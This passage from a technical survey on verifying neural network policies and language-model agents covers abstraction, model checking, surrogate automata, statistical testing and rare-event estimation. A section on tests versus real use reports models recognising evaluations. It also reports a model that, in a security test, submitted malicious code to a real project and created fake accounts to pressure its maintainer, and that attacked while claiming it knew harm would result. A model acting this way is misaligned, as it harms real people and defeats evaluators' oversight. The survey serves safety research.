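Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz applied CEGAR to single networks in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2020). Instead of grouping states, their abstraction merges neurons to produce a smaller network. If the property is y ≤ c, the smaller network's output must never be lower than the original's, so proving the property for the smaller network also proves it for the original.

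Suppose p and q lie between 0 and 1, and two neurons feed the output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p + q), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + 3q), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2.$$

The algorithm merges them by taking the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adding the outgoing weights:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p + 3q), \qquad \hat{y} = 3h.$$

The merged network's output is at most 15, which proves the property y ≤ 20. It doesn't prove y ≤ 12, because ŷ is 15 at p = q = 1. The original network outputs 11 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious, and the algorithm separates the neurons again. This merging rule works only for neurons that push the output in the same direction, so the algorithm begins by replacing each neuron with copies that each push the output in only one direction.

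Merging many neurons can make a network too coarse to prove anything. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, by Cohen, Elboher, Barrett and Katz, addresses this with CEGARETTE, a tool that abstracts and refines the property together with the network. CEGARETTE can therefore use small networks that are still accurate enough, and it needs fewer refinements. The leading tools in VNN-COMP 2025 instead kept the whole network and refined the bounds.

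### Policy predicate abstraction

All of these methods analyse a single decision, but an agent acts many times, and each action changes what the network observes next. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann point out in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that the explosion in the number of states then compounds the difficulty of analysing even one decision.

Their method, policy predicate abstraction, groups states by predicates as usual. However, it includes a step between two groups only if the policy takes such a step from at least one real state:

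$$A \to B \iff \exists x \in A,\ \exists y \in B:\ (x, \pi(x), y) \in T.$$

Each such check involves one decision, so its formula needs only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs one for every step of the run.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that an engineer had to supply the predicates in this first version. This was a serious limitation because the running time depended heavily on which predicates were chosen. In ordinary programs, a coarser abstraction is faster to compute. With a neural network, a coarse abstraction is also slow, because a large group of states is a large input region for the network and the solver has to consider many on-off patterns. Using too many predicates is slow because it produces too many groups, and the fastest runs used an intermediate number.

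Vinzent and colleagues then used CEGAR to find the predicates automatically. They had to handle a new kind of spurious path, in which every step is possible in the real system but the network would have picked a different action.

### A false alarm caused by the network

Suppose the office agent's tool layer no longer checks the gate, so safety depends on the policy. The policy observes s and the step counter n. It reads secrets only when n is below 100. With a secret in context, it redacts if n is below 500 and sends otherwise. This policy is safe because it redacts on the step after reading a secret, so it never has a secret in context at step 500 or later.

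The abstraction with the predicates "s = 1" and "b = 1" has a step from the group with s = 1 and b = 0 into the forbidden group, because the network picks send in some states of the first group. The solver returns one of these states as a witness, such as one with n = 700. When the algorithm replays the path from the start, read_secret leads to a state with s = 1 and n = 1. The tool layer would allow send there, but the network picks redact.

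An ordinary refinement has no failed condition to work with, because the tool layer blocked nothing. The replay failed because the network did not pick "send", and the exact boundary between the inputs where it picks "send" and those where it doesn't may be very complicated. Vinzent and colleagues approximate this boundary by witness splitting, which adds simple predicates that separate the state in the replay from the witness. In this example the new predicate is "n < 700".

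The next witness might be at n = 650, which leads to the predicate "n < 650", and so on until the algorithm reaches "n < 500". That predicate is enough for a proof because the policy reads secrets only before step 100, so no abstract step leads to a group with both s = 1 and n ≥ 500. The number of refinements depends on which witnesses the solver returns, just as CEGAR on ordinary programs depends on the choice of interpolant.

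Vinzent and colleagues also tried a blunter method called concretization exclusion, which separates the replayed state from all other states. In the example, it would add "n ≤ 0" and "n ≥ 2", which don't indicate where the network's behaviour changes. The method was faster on 11 problems, mostly easy ones, but solved three fewer overall.

To save time, the algorithm replays only one real run for each abstract path, so it may label a path spurious when a different starting state would have led to a real violation. The final answer is still correct because later refinements separate the starting states. Vinzent and colleagues proved that the algorithm always ends with either a proof or a real violation. As with CEGAR on other finite systems, their result doesn't establish how long that takes.

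### Twenty-seven policies

The experiments covered 27 policies for three kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld, the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, and a state with too many blocks on the table is unsafe. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles on a 3 × 3 board, and certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck must deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity.

Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some policies took the cost of each move into account, while others ignored it. Moves failed at random during training, but the verifier allowed for failure at any time, so its guarantee covers the worst case. The verifier had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy.

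| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks, costs ignored | safe, 8.1 h | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, costs considered | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
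| 6 blocks, costs considered | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | undecided |
| 8 blocks, costs considered | unsafe, 3 min | undecided | undecided |
| 8-puzzle, costs considered | unsafe, 2.2 h | undecided | undecided |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

With witness splitting, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found violations in six and left seven undecided. The proofs cover runs of any length from the given starting states, so they are much stronger than a proof about one decision. But the problems are small. The 8-puzzle's tiles have only 362,880 arrangements, although the state also records the cost of moving each tile.

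Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates. Two proofs for the 8-puzzle used more, 123 and 128, and took almost the full 12 hours. Cimatti and colleagues' method handled several hundred predicates, but on problems without a neural network.

The undecided cases seem to have failed in two different ways. Some had reached between 63 and 86 predicates when time ran out. Three of the policies with 64 neurons per layer had reached only 14, 21 and 26 predicates, which suggests that individual queries about the network were already too slow.

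Search order made a large difference. Each round of CEGAR needs only one path to the forbidden outcome, so the tool first explored the groups that matched the forbidden outcome on the most predicates. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer problems.

### Why the general-purpose tools failed

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the same problems, including the networks, for nuXmv, an established model checker that offers many of the methods from earlier sections. It found violations in all six unsafe policies, in three cases much faster than their own tool. The violations took at most four steps, so bounded searches could find them easily. But nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, and its IC3 and conventional CEGAR engines did not finish on any problem.

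Vinzent and colleagues attribute this to the way a solver has to represent a neuron. If z is the neuron's input and h its output, the formula for ReLU is

$$(z \le 0 \wedge h = 0) \;\vee\; (z > 0 \wedge h = z).$$

Encoding a neural-network policy takes one disjunction (an "or") per neuron. The original office agent's rule for sending is "g = 0". With a policy network of two layers of 64 neurons, the rule becomes "the network picks send", which contains 128 disjunctions. Standard tools were not designed for such conditions. In bounded model checking, a ten-step run would contain 1,280 disjunctions.

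A likely reason IC3 failed is that it relies on a very large number of fast queries. IC3 solved one of Bradley's hardware benchmarks in three minutes, but at one second per query it would have taken almost nine days. The length of runs can't explain the failure, because IC3 also considers one step at a time.

Generalisation probably suffers too, because a network usually reads every state variable, and changing any of them may change its choice.

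Policy predicate abstraction also requires solving queries about the network, but it tries easier versions first. It lets whole-number variables take fractional values and passes the relaxed query to Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the exact one. General-purpose tools might do much better with the same relaxation and solver, so nuXmv's results don't show that IC3 could never work on policies.

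### Bounding a probability

A policy may be acceptable if the forbidden outcome is possible but unlikely enough. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to systems where actions have partly random results. The engineer sets an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching the forbidden outcome. Where the system description allows several possibilities without giving their probabilities, the algorithm assumes the one most likely to lead to the forbidden outcome.

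Refinement is much harder than before, but computing the abstraction is not. A single path may be too improbable to exceed the limit, so a counterexample is now a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Such a set can be spurious even if every path in it is real. Suppose the limit is 10% and the abstraction contains two paths with a probability of 6% each, for a total of 12%. If one is possible only from starting state x and the other only from starting state y, no real starting state has a risk above 6%. The algorithm then adds predicates that separate x from y.

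The tool can also calculate upper and lower bounds on the risk by repeating the check with different limits. Vinzent and colleagues report that the tool obtained informative bounds on probabilistic versions of their earlier problems. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers, given a direct translation of the same problems, solved almost none of them. The randomness in this work comes from the environment, and the policy still picks a fixed action in each state.

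### Networks that control machines

Other research concerns networks that steer physical systems, such as cars and aircraft, whose states change continuously. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 such problems. The tools start with a set of possible starting states and calculate a slightly larger set that certainly contains every state the system could reach by the next decision. They repeat this step until they reach the time limit in the specification.

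This approach is closer to enumeration than to CEGAR or IC3, although the tools split the starting set when their results are too imprecise. It also covers only a fixed period, so a proof that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds doesn't guarantee that it will in the sixth.

The networks had at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Each problem covered a period of between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The controllers act every 0.02 to one second, so most of the problems involve between 10 and 50 decisions. The exception is balancing a pole on a cart, where the controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA was the only tool to verify this problem, and it did so for a smaller set of starting states, in which each variable's range was cut to 40% of its original width.

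Long sequences are difficult because the errors compound. If each step made the calculated set 5% wider than necessary, the set would be about 11 times too wide after 50 steps and about 39 billion times too wide after 500. Similarly, in a spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but the set that CORA calculates grows out of control. No tool has solved this problem for the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's safety rule, which limits the craft's speed by a nonlinear function of its distance from the target.

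Splitting the starting set reduces the error but adds computing time. To verify the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. CORA verified the same controller in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify it only with each starting range cut to 1% of its original width.

A network's training can affect verification time more than its size does. In one navigation problem, two networks of identical design were each used to control a robot that had to avoid an obstacle. The first was trained in the ordinary way, and the second on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, which made its behaviour less sensitive to small changes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

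Progress on these problems has been slow recently. The organisers reused the 12 problems from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as they had that year, though JuliaReach was considerably faster on several.

### Inductive invariants for neural controllers

An inductive invariant would remove the time limit, because it covers runs of any length. The difficult part is consecution, which requires that no step chosen by the network leads out of the invariant F:

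$$F(x) \wedge a = \pi(x) \wedge T(x, a, x') \Rightarrow F(x').$$

This formula combines the whole network with the whole environment. Zhou and Tripakis, in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, separate the two with an intermediate condition B, which describes what the network may do in each state:

$$F(x) \wedge a = \pi(x) \Rightarrow B(x, a), \qquad B(x, a) \wedge T(x, a, x') \Rightarrow F(x').$$

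A network verifier can check the formula on the left because it concerns a single decision. The one on the right does not include the network, so an ordinary solver can handle it.

For the office agent without a gate check, a suitable invariant is "b = 0, and either s = 0 or n < 500". For B, an engineer could use "b = 0, the agent sends only if s = 0, and it reads secrets only if n < 100". A network verifier would confirm that the policy obeys B whenever the invariant holds. The engineer could then easily check that any agent obeying B preserves the invariant. Retraining the network would require a new proof of only the left-hand formula.

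Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm finds B automatically, and in their case studies it cut verification time from hours to seconds. But someone still has to propose the invariant F, whereas IC3 finds invariants for circuits automatically.

A second network can learn the invariant instead. VNN-COMP 2025 included a set of such problems called cersyve, in which a trained network marks states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state meets the safety rule and that the controller never takes the system out of the marked set. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six of the learned invariants correct and six incorrect. The systems had two to six state variables, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

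### The distance to a language model

Llama-3.1-8B, the small language model that Wei and colleagues tested on loop invariants, has 8 billion parameters, 58 times as many as VGG16 and about 100,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer in VNN-COMP. Llama's 32 layers contain about 459,000 units comparable to a policy's hidden neurons (14,336 per layer), while the largest policies that Vinzent and colleagues verified had 128 hidden neurons.

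Even this comparison is too favourable, because a language model applies all of its units to every token (a short piece of text) in its input. A 1,000-token prompt involves about 459 million unit activations. The model also generates its answer one token at a time, processing each new token before producing the next. An agent whose first action is a 50-token tool call therefore needs 50 passes through the network before it acts, as many as there were decisions in the quadrotor problem.

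These obstacles come from network size, and better algorithms and hardware may reduce them. The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now take less than two minutes. Steady improvement would still not be enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude, especially since the number of on-off patterns can double with each additional unit. Other obstacles would remain even for a tiny language model.

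One difficulty is that the inputs are text. A range such as "each pixel may change by 1/255" is easy to write down, but no such range contains exactly the emails that ask an agent to reveal a secret. In the safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP, researchers work around this by starting with a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and generating variations with the same meaning. A language model converts each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier on the smallest box that contains all of these lists.

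A proof then covers the classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. It covers the variations the researchers generated, but another paraphrase may lie outside the box. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so a violation may not correspond to a real input. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 647.

Language-model agents are also harder to verify because their actions depend on the whole conversation, including earlier tool results. The policies that Vinzent and colleagues verified choose an action using only the current values of a few whole-number variables. The conversation can formally serve as the state, and the number of possible states is finite because the model can read only a limited amount of text. But Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹⁰⁰ possible texts of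 1,000 tokens. Useful predicates would have to describe what a text means, and no solver has a theory for reasoning about meaning.

The method also needs complete descriptions of the network and its surroundings. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* lists this as a limit on its use even for small policies. For a commercial language model, only the developer has the weights. The surroundings of an office agent include the people who write to it and the websites it reads. An engineer could assume that these might produce any text, but the proof would then have to cover every possible prompt.

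Finally, a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually draws one at random. Unless that software excludes unlikely tokens, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every tool call the agent could write. It is then impossible to prove that the model never writes a forbidden call, however it was trained. A proof could at best bound the probability. Even if that probability were one in a billion per action, an agent that took a million actions would have about a 0.1% chance of writing the forbidden call at least once.

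## Can a language model's own choices be checked by querying it?

Language models are far too large for the solvers that verified small policies, but an engineer with access to a model can describe a situation in a prompt and record the action the model picks, without analyzing the network's internals. The strength of the conclusion depends on how many of the relevant situations the queries cover and on what justifies extending the results to the rest.

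### Asking about every state

In a small enough task, the queries can cover every state the agent can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool that does this. It treats the policy as a chain of three functions,

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s))),$$

where I describes the state s in a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the model's answer. The tool begins at the starting state, asks for an action, and works out every state that the action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm, an established model checker, then calculates the exact probability that the agent ever reaches a forbidden state.

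Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks. In Taxi, the forbidden outcome is running out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it is falling through one of four holes while crossing a 4 × 4 grid of ice. The agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In Stock Market, the forbidden outcome is losing all money and shares. The table gives the probability of the forbidden outcome, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row shows a small network trained for each task.

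| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Task-specific network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's 0 on Frozen Lake is weak evidence that it can navigate around holes. The agent could reach only 4 states, with 10 possible steps among them. Only a policy of always trying to move up fits these numbers, and it keeps the agent in the top row, which contains neither holes nor the goal.

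Because the tool needs only the model's answers, it would work unchanged on much larger and better models. But it needs a full answer for every state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Policy predicate abstraction can check a whole group of states with one solver query, whereas this tool can't infer the model's choice in one state from its answer in another.

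The results are exact only under two conditions. One is a fixed random seed, which removes chance from the choice of tokens, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. The results cover only the policy that this seed produces, and another seed may give a different action in any state. The software that Gross and colleagues used to run the model did not provide the probability of each token. If it had, the tool could have treated the model's choice as one more random event.

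The other condition is that the agent has no memory, so the prompt describes only the current state. An agent that sees its whole conversation almost never returns to an earlier state, so there is always another state to query.

The result also depends on the prompt's wording and on the function that extracts the action. DeepSeek-R1's 0 on Taxi includes two answers that contained no valid action.

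### Learning an automaton from the network

When an agent can meet too many situations to list, a small surrogate can stand in for the agent's network. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a summary of what they have read. The networks in the paper accept or reject each sequence. The surrogate is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that does the same and is easy to check exhaustively.

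The method builds on L*, an algorithm by Angluin that learns an automaton by asking whether the system accepts particular sequences and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The network can answer questions about single sequences, but no one can say whether an automaton matches the network on all of them. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore replace that question with a check against the property and a random test:

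1. The learner queries the network and proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the property forbids.
3. If it finds one, the algorithm gives that sequence to the network. If the network accepts it, the algorithm reports a real fault and stops. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the learner uses it to correct the automaton.
4. If the model checker finds none, the algorithm tries random sequences, looking for one that the network accepts but the automaton rejects. Any such sequence also goes back to the learner. If a large enough sample contains none, the algorithm reports "property satisfied".

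Suppose a recurrent network replaces the office agent's gate. It reads the list of actions so far and approves or rejects it, and it must never approve a list in which send follows read_secret with no redact in between. After a few queries, the learner proposes an automaton that approves everything. The model checker finds that this automaton allows "read_secret, send", but the network rejects that list, so the counterexample is spurious. The learner makes more queries and adds states. The next automaton allows "read_secret, read_secret, send", and the network approves that list too, so the algorithm has found a real leak before learning most of what the network does.

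For their main comparison, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks to imitate random automata with at most 30 states and checked the networks against 138 properties. They compared their method with random testing and with learning an accurate automaton and then checking it.

| Method | Faults found | Average time | Average queries | Average length of faulty sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
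| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |
| Learn first, check later | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |

The learning-first method worked mostly on details irrelevant to the property. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method. An earlier version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020), shows the same contrast on seven networks trained with real records of contacts between people. The property-directed method found a fault in each network with a two-state automaton in an average of 0.4 seconds, while the learning-first method took about 11 minutes.

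Random testing found the most faults in the larger comparison, so the surrogate's main advantages were speed and short counterexamples. Short counterexamples often reveal a pattern. For 81 of the 109 faults, repeating one part of the faulty sequence produced many more faults.

A reported fault is certain, because the network itself accepted the forbidden sequence. "Property satisfied" is a statistical claim about a sequence w drawn at random from the distribution used for testing. With confidence of at least 1 − γ,

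$$\Pr(\text{the network accepts } w \text{ and the property forbids } w) < \varepsilon.$$

The experiments set both ε and γ to 0.0005. By default, the test sequences consist of symbols chosen uniformly at random, so they look nothing like the actions an office agent takes at work. A gate that approved a leak only after one particular sequence of 20 actions would almost certainly pass the test, because three possible actions can form about 3.5 billion sequences of that length.

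Language-model agents would be harder to learn. For each state of the automaton, the learner has to try every possible next symbol, which is feasible with the five symbols in the main experiments but not with 128,000 tokens, so an engineer would first have to sort the agent's behaviour into a few kinds of event. The method also assumes that the system gives the same answer each time it gets the same query. Even if it does, the learner may never finish, because some networks follow rules that no finite automaton can express.

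### A Markov chain from an agent's logs

A surrogate can include probabilities instead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds one from records of an agent's past runs. An engineer chooses predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The program then counts how often the agent moved from each combination of truth values to each of the others. In the paper's example, the records contain 184 steps that began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. The stove came on in 31 of them, which gives that transition a probability of about 17%.

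The result is a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability attached to every step. A model checker can calculate the chance of reaching the forbidden outcome from any state. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the current state and intervenes if the estimated chance of reaching that outcome is too high.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 10.4%. When a warning was added to the prompt instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks.

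ProbGuard was also tested on driving software that does not use a language model. Its earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, but at the threshold that produced this warning, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

These results support ProbGuard as a warning system, but they don't bound the probability of a rare outcome. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. By their analysis, a guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, and a weaker guarantee for driving would take between 185 and 1,016. Even then, the calculated probability would only be within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence, so a calculated risk of zero would be compatible with a real risk of almost 10%.

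If a step never occurs in the records, its estimated probability depends mostly on the counting convention. Plain counting gives zero. ProbGuard's household version adds 1 to the count of every step that the engineer considers possible. If the records contain 30 steps from a state with four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. Neither method is much help in estimating the probability of an event that happens once in a million runs.

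The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of predicates. In the office agent, (s, g, b) is (0, 0, 0) both before the agent reads a secret and after it redacts one. If the model copied part of the secret into its notes before the redaction, it may behave very differently afterwards, but the chain treats both situations as the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such errors.

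### What a clean test record shows

Testing does not require a surrogate. Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of causing the forbidden outcome in any one run. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value for which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

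If an agent completes a thousand test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing that record. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

A limit of one leak per million runs may still be too weak, because a company that runs such an agent 10 million times a year could see ten leaks.

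Khmelnitsky and colleagues' random tests follow almost the same rule, with higher confidence. Their first test of an automaton uses about 16,600 sequences, and each later test uses about 1,400 more than the last, to offset the extra chance that each repetition gives a faulty network to pass by luck. A developer who retests an agent after each repair has the same problem. If 20 successive versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

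The rule also requires independent runs. Repeating 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each gives 3 million runs, but if failure depends mainly on the prompt, the evidence is closer to that from 1,000 independent runs. The rule also describes an average over prompts, so it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the one prompt that causes a leak and reuses it.

### Estimating rarer outputs

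Researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities without waiting for failures to occur. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares methods for estimating how often a very small transformer, given random inputs, ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next. Methods that sampled inputs likely to produce the token were more accurate on average than methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activations.

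*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using an estimator that splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of some score, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on through nine levels, the overall probability is one in a billion. Each one-in-ten probability is large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

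Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the model's output, which is closer to the question of how often an agent will write a forbidden tool call. They use importance sampling. They alter the model's weights so that the rare outcome becomes common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

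$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i).$$

Here yᵢ is an output of the altered model, and p and q are its probabilities under the original and altered models. Φ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. If an output has a probability of one in a billion in the original model and one in two in the altered one, each occurrence counts as two in a billion. About half the samples will be that output, so the average is about one in a billion.

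Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (about 2.6 billion). In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens. For events of this kind with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation spent on altering the model. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repetitions, on average. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a one-in-a-billion event with a standard error of 10%.

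However, the method can miss part of the risk. Suppose the original model can cause a leak by two routes, the first with a probability of 1 in ten billion and the second 9 in ten billion. If the altered model takes the first route in half its runs and the second in only one run in a million, 128 samples will almost certainly show only the first. The estimate will then be about 1 in ten billion, a tenth of the true total, and the error will not be detectable from the samples. Yang and colleagues make this less likely by penalising the altered model for departing too far from the original, but they stress that sampling cannot guarantee that every route is covered. The method therefore gives an estimate without the guaranteed upper limit that the 3/n rule provides.

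The method also requires the model's weights, so a company that rents a model from its developer cannot use it without the developer's help. Someone also has to design a score that steers the altered model towards the outcome. This is easy when the outcome is a single token, but harder when it is a series of tool calls that together expose a secret.

For a single token v there is a simpler option, which Yang and colleagues used to obtain the true values. At each position in an ordinary output, the model already assigns v a probability, even if it picks another token. Adding up these probabilities until v first appears, and averaging over many outputs, gives the probability that v appears at all:

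$$\Pr(v \text{ appears}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf{1}\{v \notin y_{<\ell}\}\right].$$

If an agent's tool-call format represents each tool's name as a single token, an engineer with access to the model's next-token probabilities could estimate how often the model calls a given tool in response to a given prompt. Whether the call is harmful may still depend on its arguments.

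### When tests differ from use

All these statistical results apply to the prompts and conditions tested. They carry over to real use only if the agent behaves the same way there, and capable models can often tell when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests, its model Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

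An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how much this complicates the evidence. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

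*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when researchers replayed the scenario, but more often wrote that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters because better training would also reduce attacks in real use, but recognising the test might not.

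Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 29% of them. Only the other 71% of runs are evidence about real use, so the 3/n rule's upper limit on the failure rate in use rises to about 4.2/n. If the model recognises every test, even 3 million clean runs place no limit on that rate. Evaluators cannot easily tell how many tests a model recognises, because it may recognise one without writing that down.

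Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model about an action is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

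The exhaustive method of Gross and colleagues avoids this problem within its narrow limits. With a fixed seed and no memory, the agent in use receives exactly the prompts that the tool has already tried, so the model has no way to distinguish testing from use.

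## What can be proved if the model is assumed capable of choosing any action?

Tests and queries do not establish what a language model will do with a prompt that nobody has tried. An engineer can avoid having to predict this by assuming that the model may make any tool call at any moment. The formal description of the agent then replaces the model with an unrestricted choice among tool calls, and the engineer tries to prove that the tool layer still prevents the forbidden outcome. This is the most direct way to apply CEGAR and IC3 to agents, because the remaining description contains only ordinary software.

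### Why one proof covers every model

Restricting a system to a policy only removes steps. This remains true of a language model, even though its choice depends on the whole conversation and on chance. Whatever call the model writes, the tool layer either executes it, which is one of the steps in T, or refuses it, which changes nothing. Every run under any model π is therefore a path through T:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(T^{\pi}) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}(T) \quad \text{for every } \pi,$$

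where Reach is the set of reachable states. The unrestricted choice is thus a sound abstraction of any model. The proof mentions no weights, so it still holds after retraining or if the company switches to another developer's model. It also holds under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, because the attack can only change which call the model picks.

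The proof that IC3 found for the office agent already allows the model to choose any action, because the solver checked every action in every state. The invariant is that nothing has leaked and the gate is closed whenever a secret is in context. It therefore holds even for a model that is trying to leak secrets.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, also treats the language model as an adversary that may write any call. *Lean4Agent* (2026) instead assumes that the model performs each step of a workflow correctly, then checks that the steps fit together. Such a proof can catch a badly designed workflow, but it no longer applies once the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction.

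The stronger guarantee also depends on conditions, which Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) list in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* for a tool layer they built at the software company Redpanda Data. Every relevant call must pass through the tool layer. The agent must be unable to change the rules or pose as a different agent, and the software that translates calls so that the rules can be applied must not leave anything out. These conditions concern the software, so they don't depend on the model. But if one of them doesn't hold, a more capable model is more likely to find the gap.

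### A new tool needs one new check

Suppose the company gives the office agent a mail search tool, search_mail. The tool sets s to 1 because a search may bring up a confidential message, but the programmer forgets to make it close the gate. IC3's earlier proof depended on no action leading to the state s = 1, g = 0, b = 0. Now search_mail leads there directly from the starting state, and a send from there sets b to 1. IC3 reports a two-step fault, search_mail followed by send. A review of each tool separately could easily miss this fault, because neither tool is dangerous alone.

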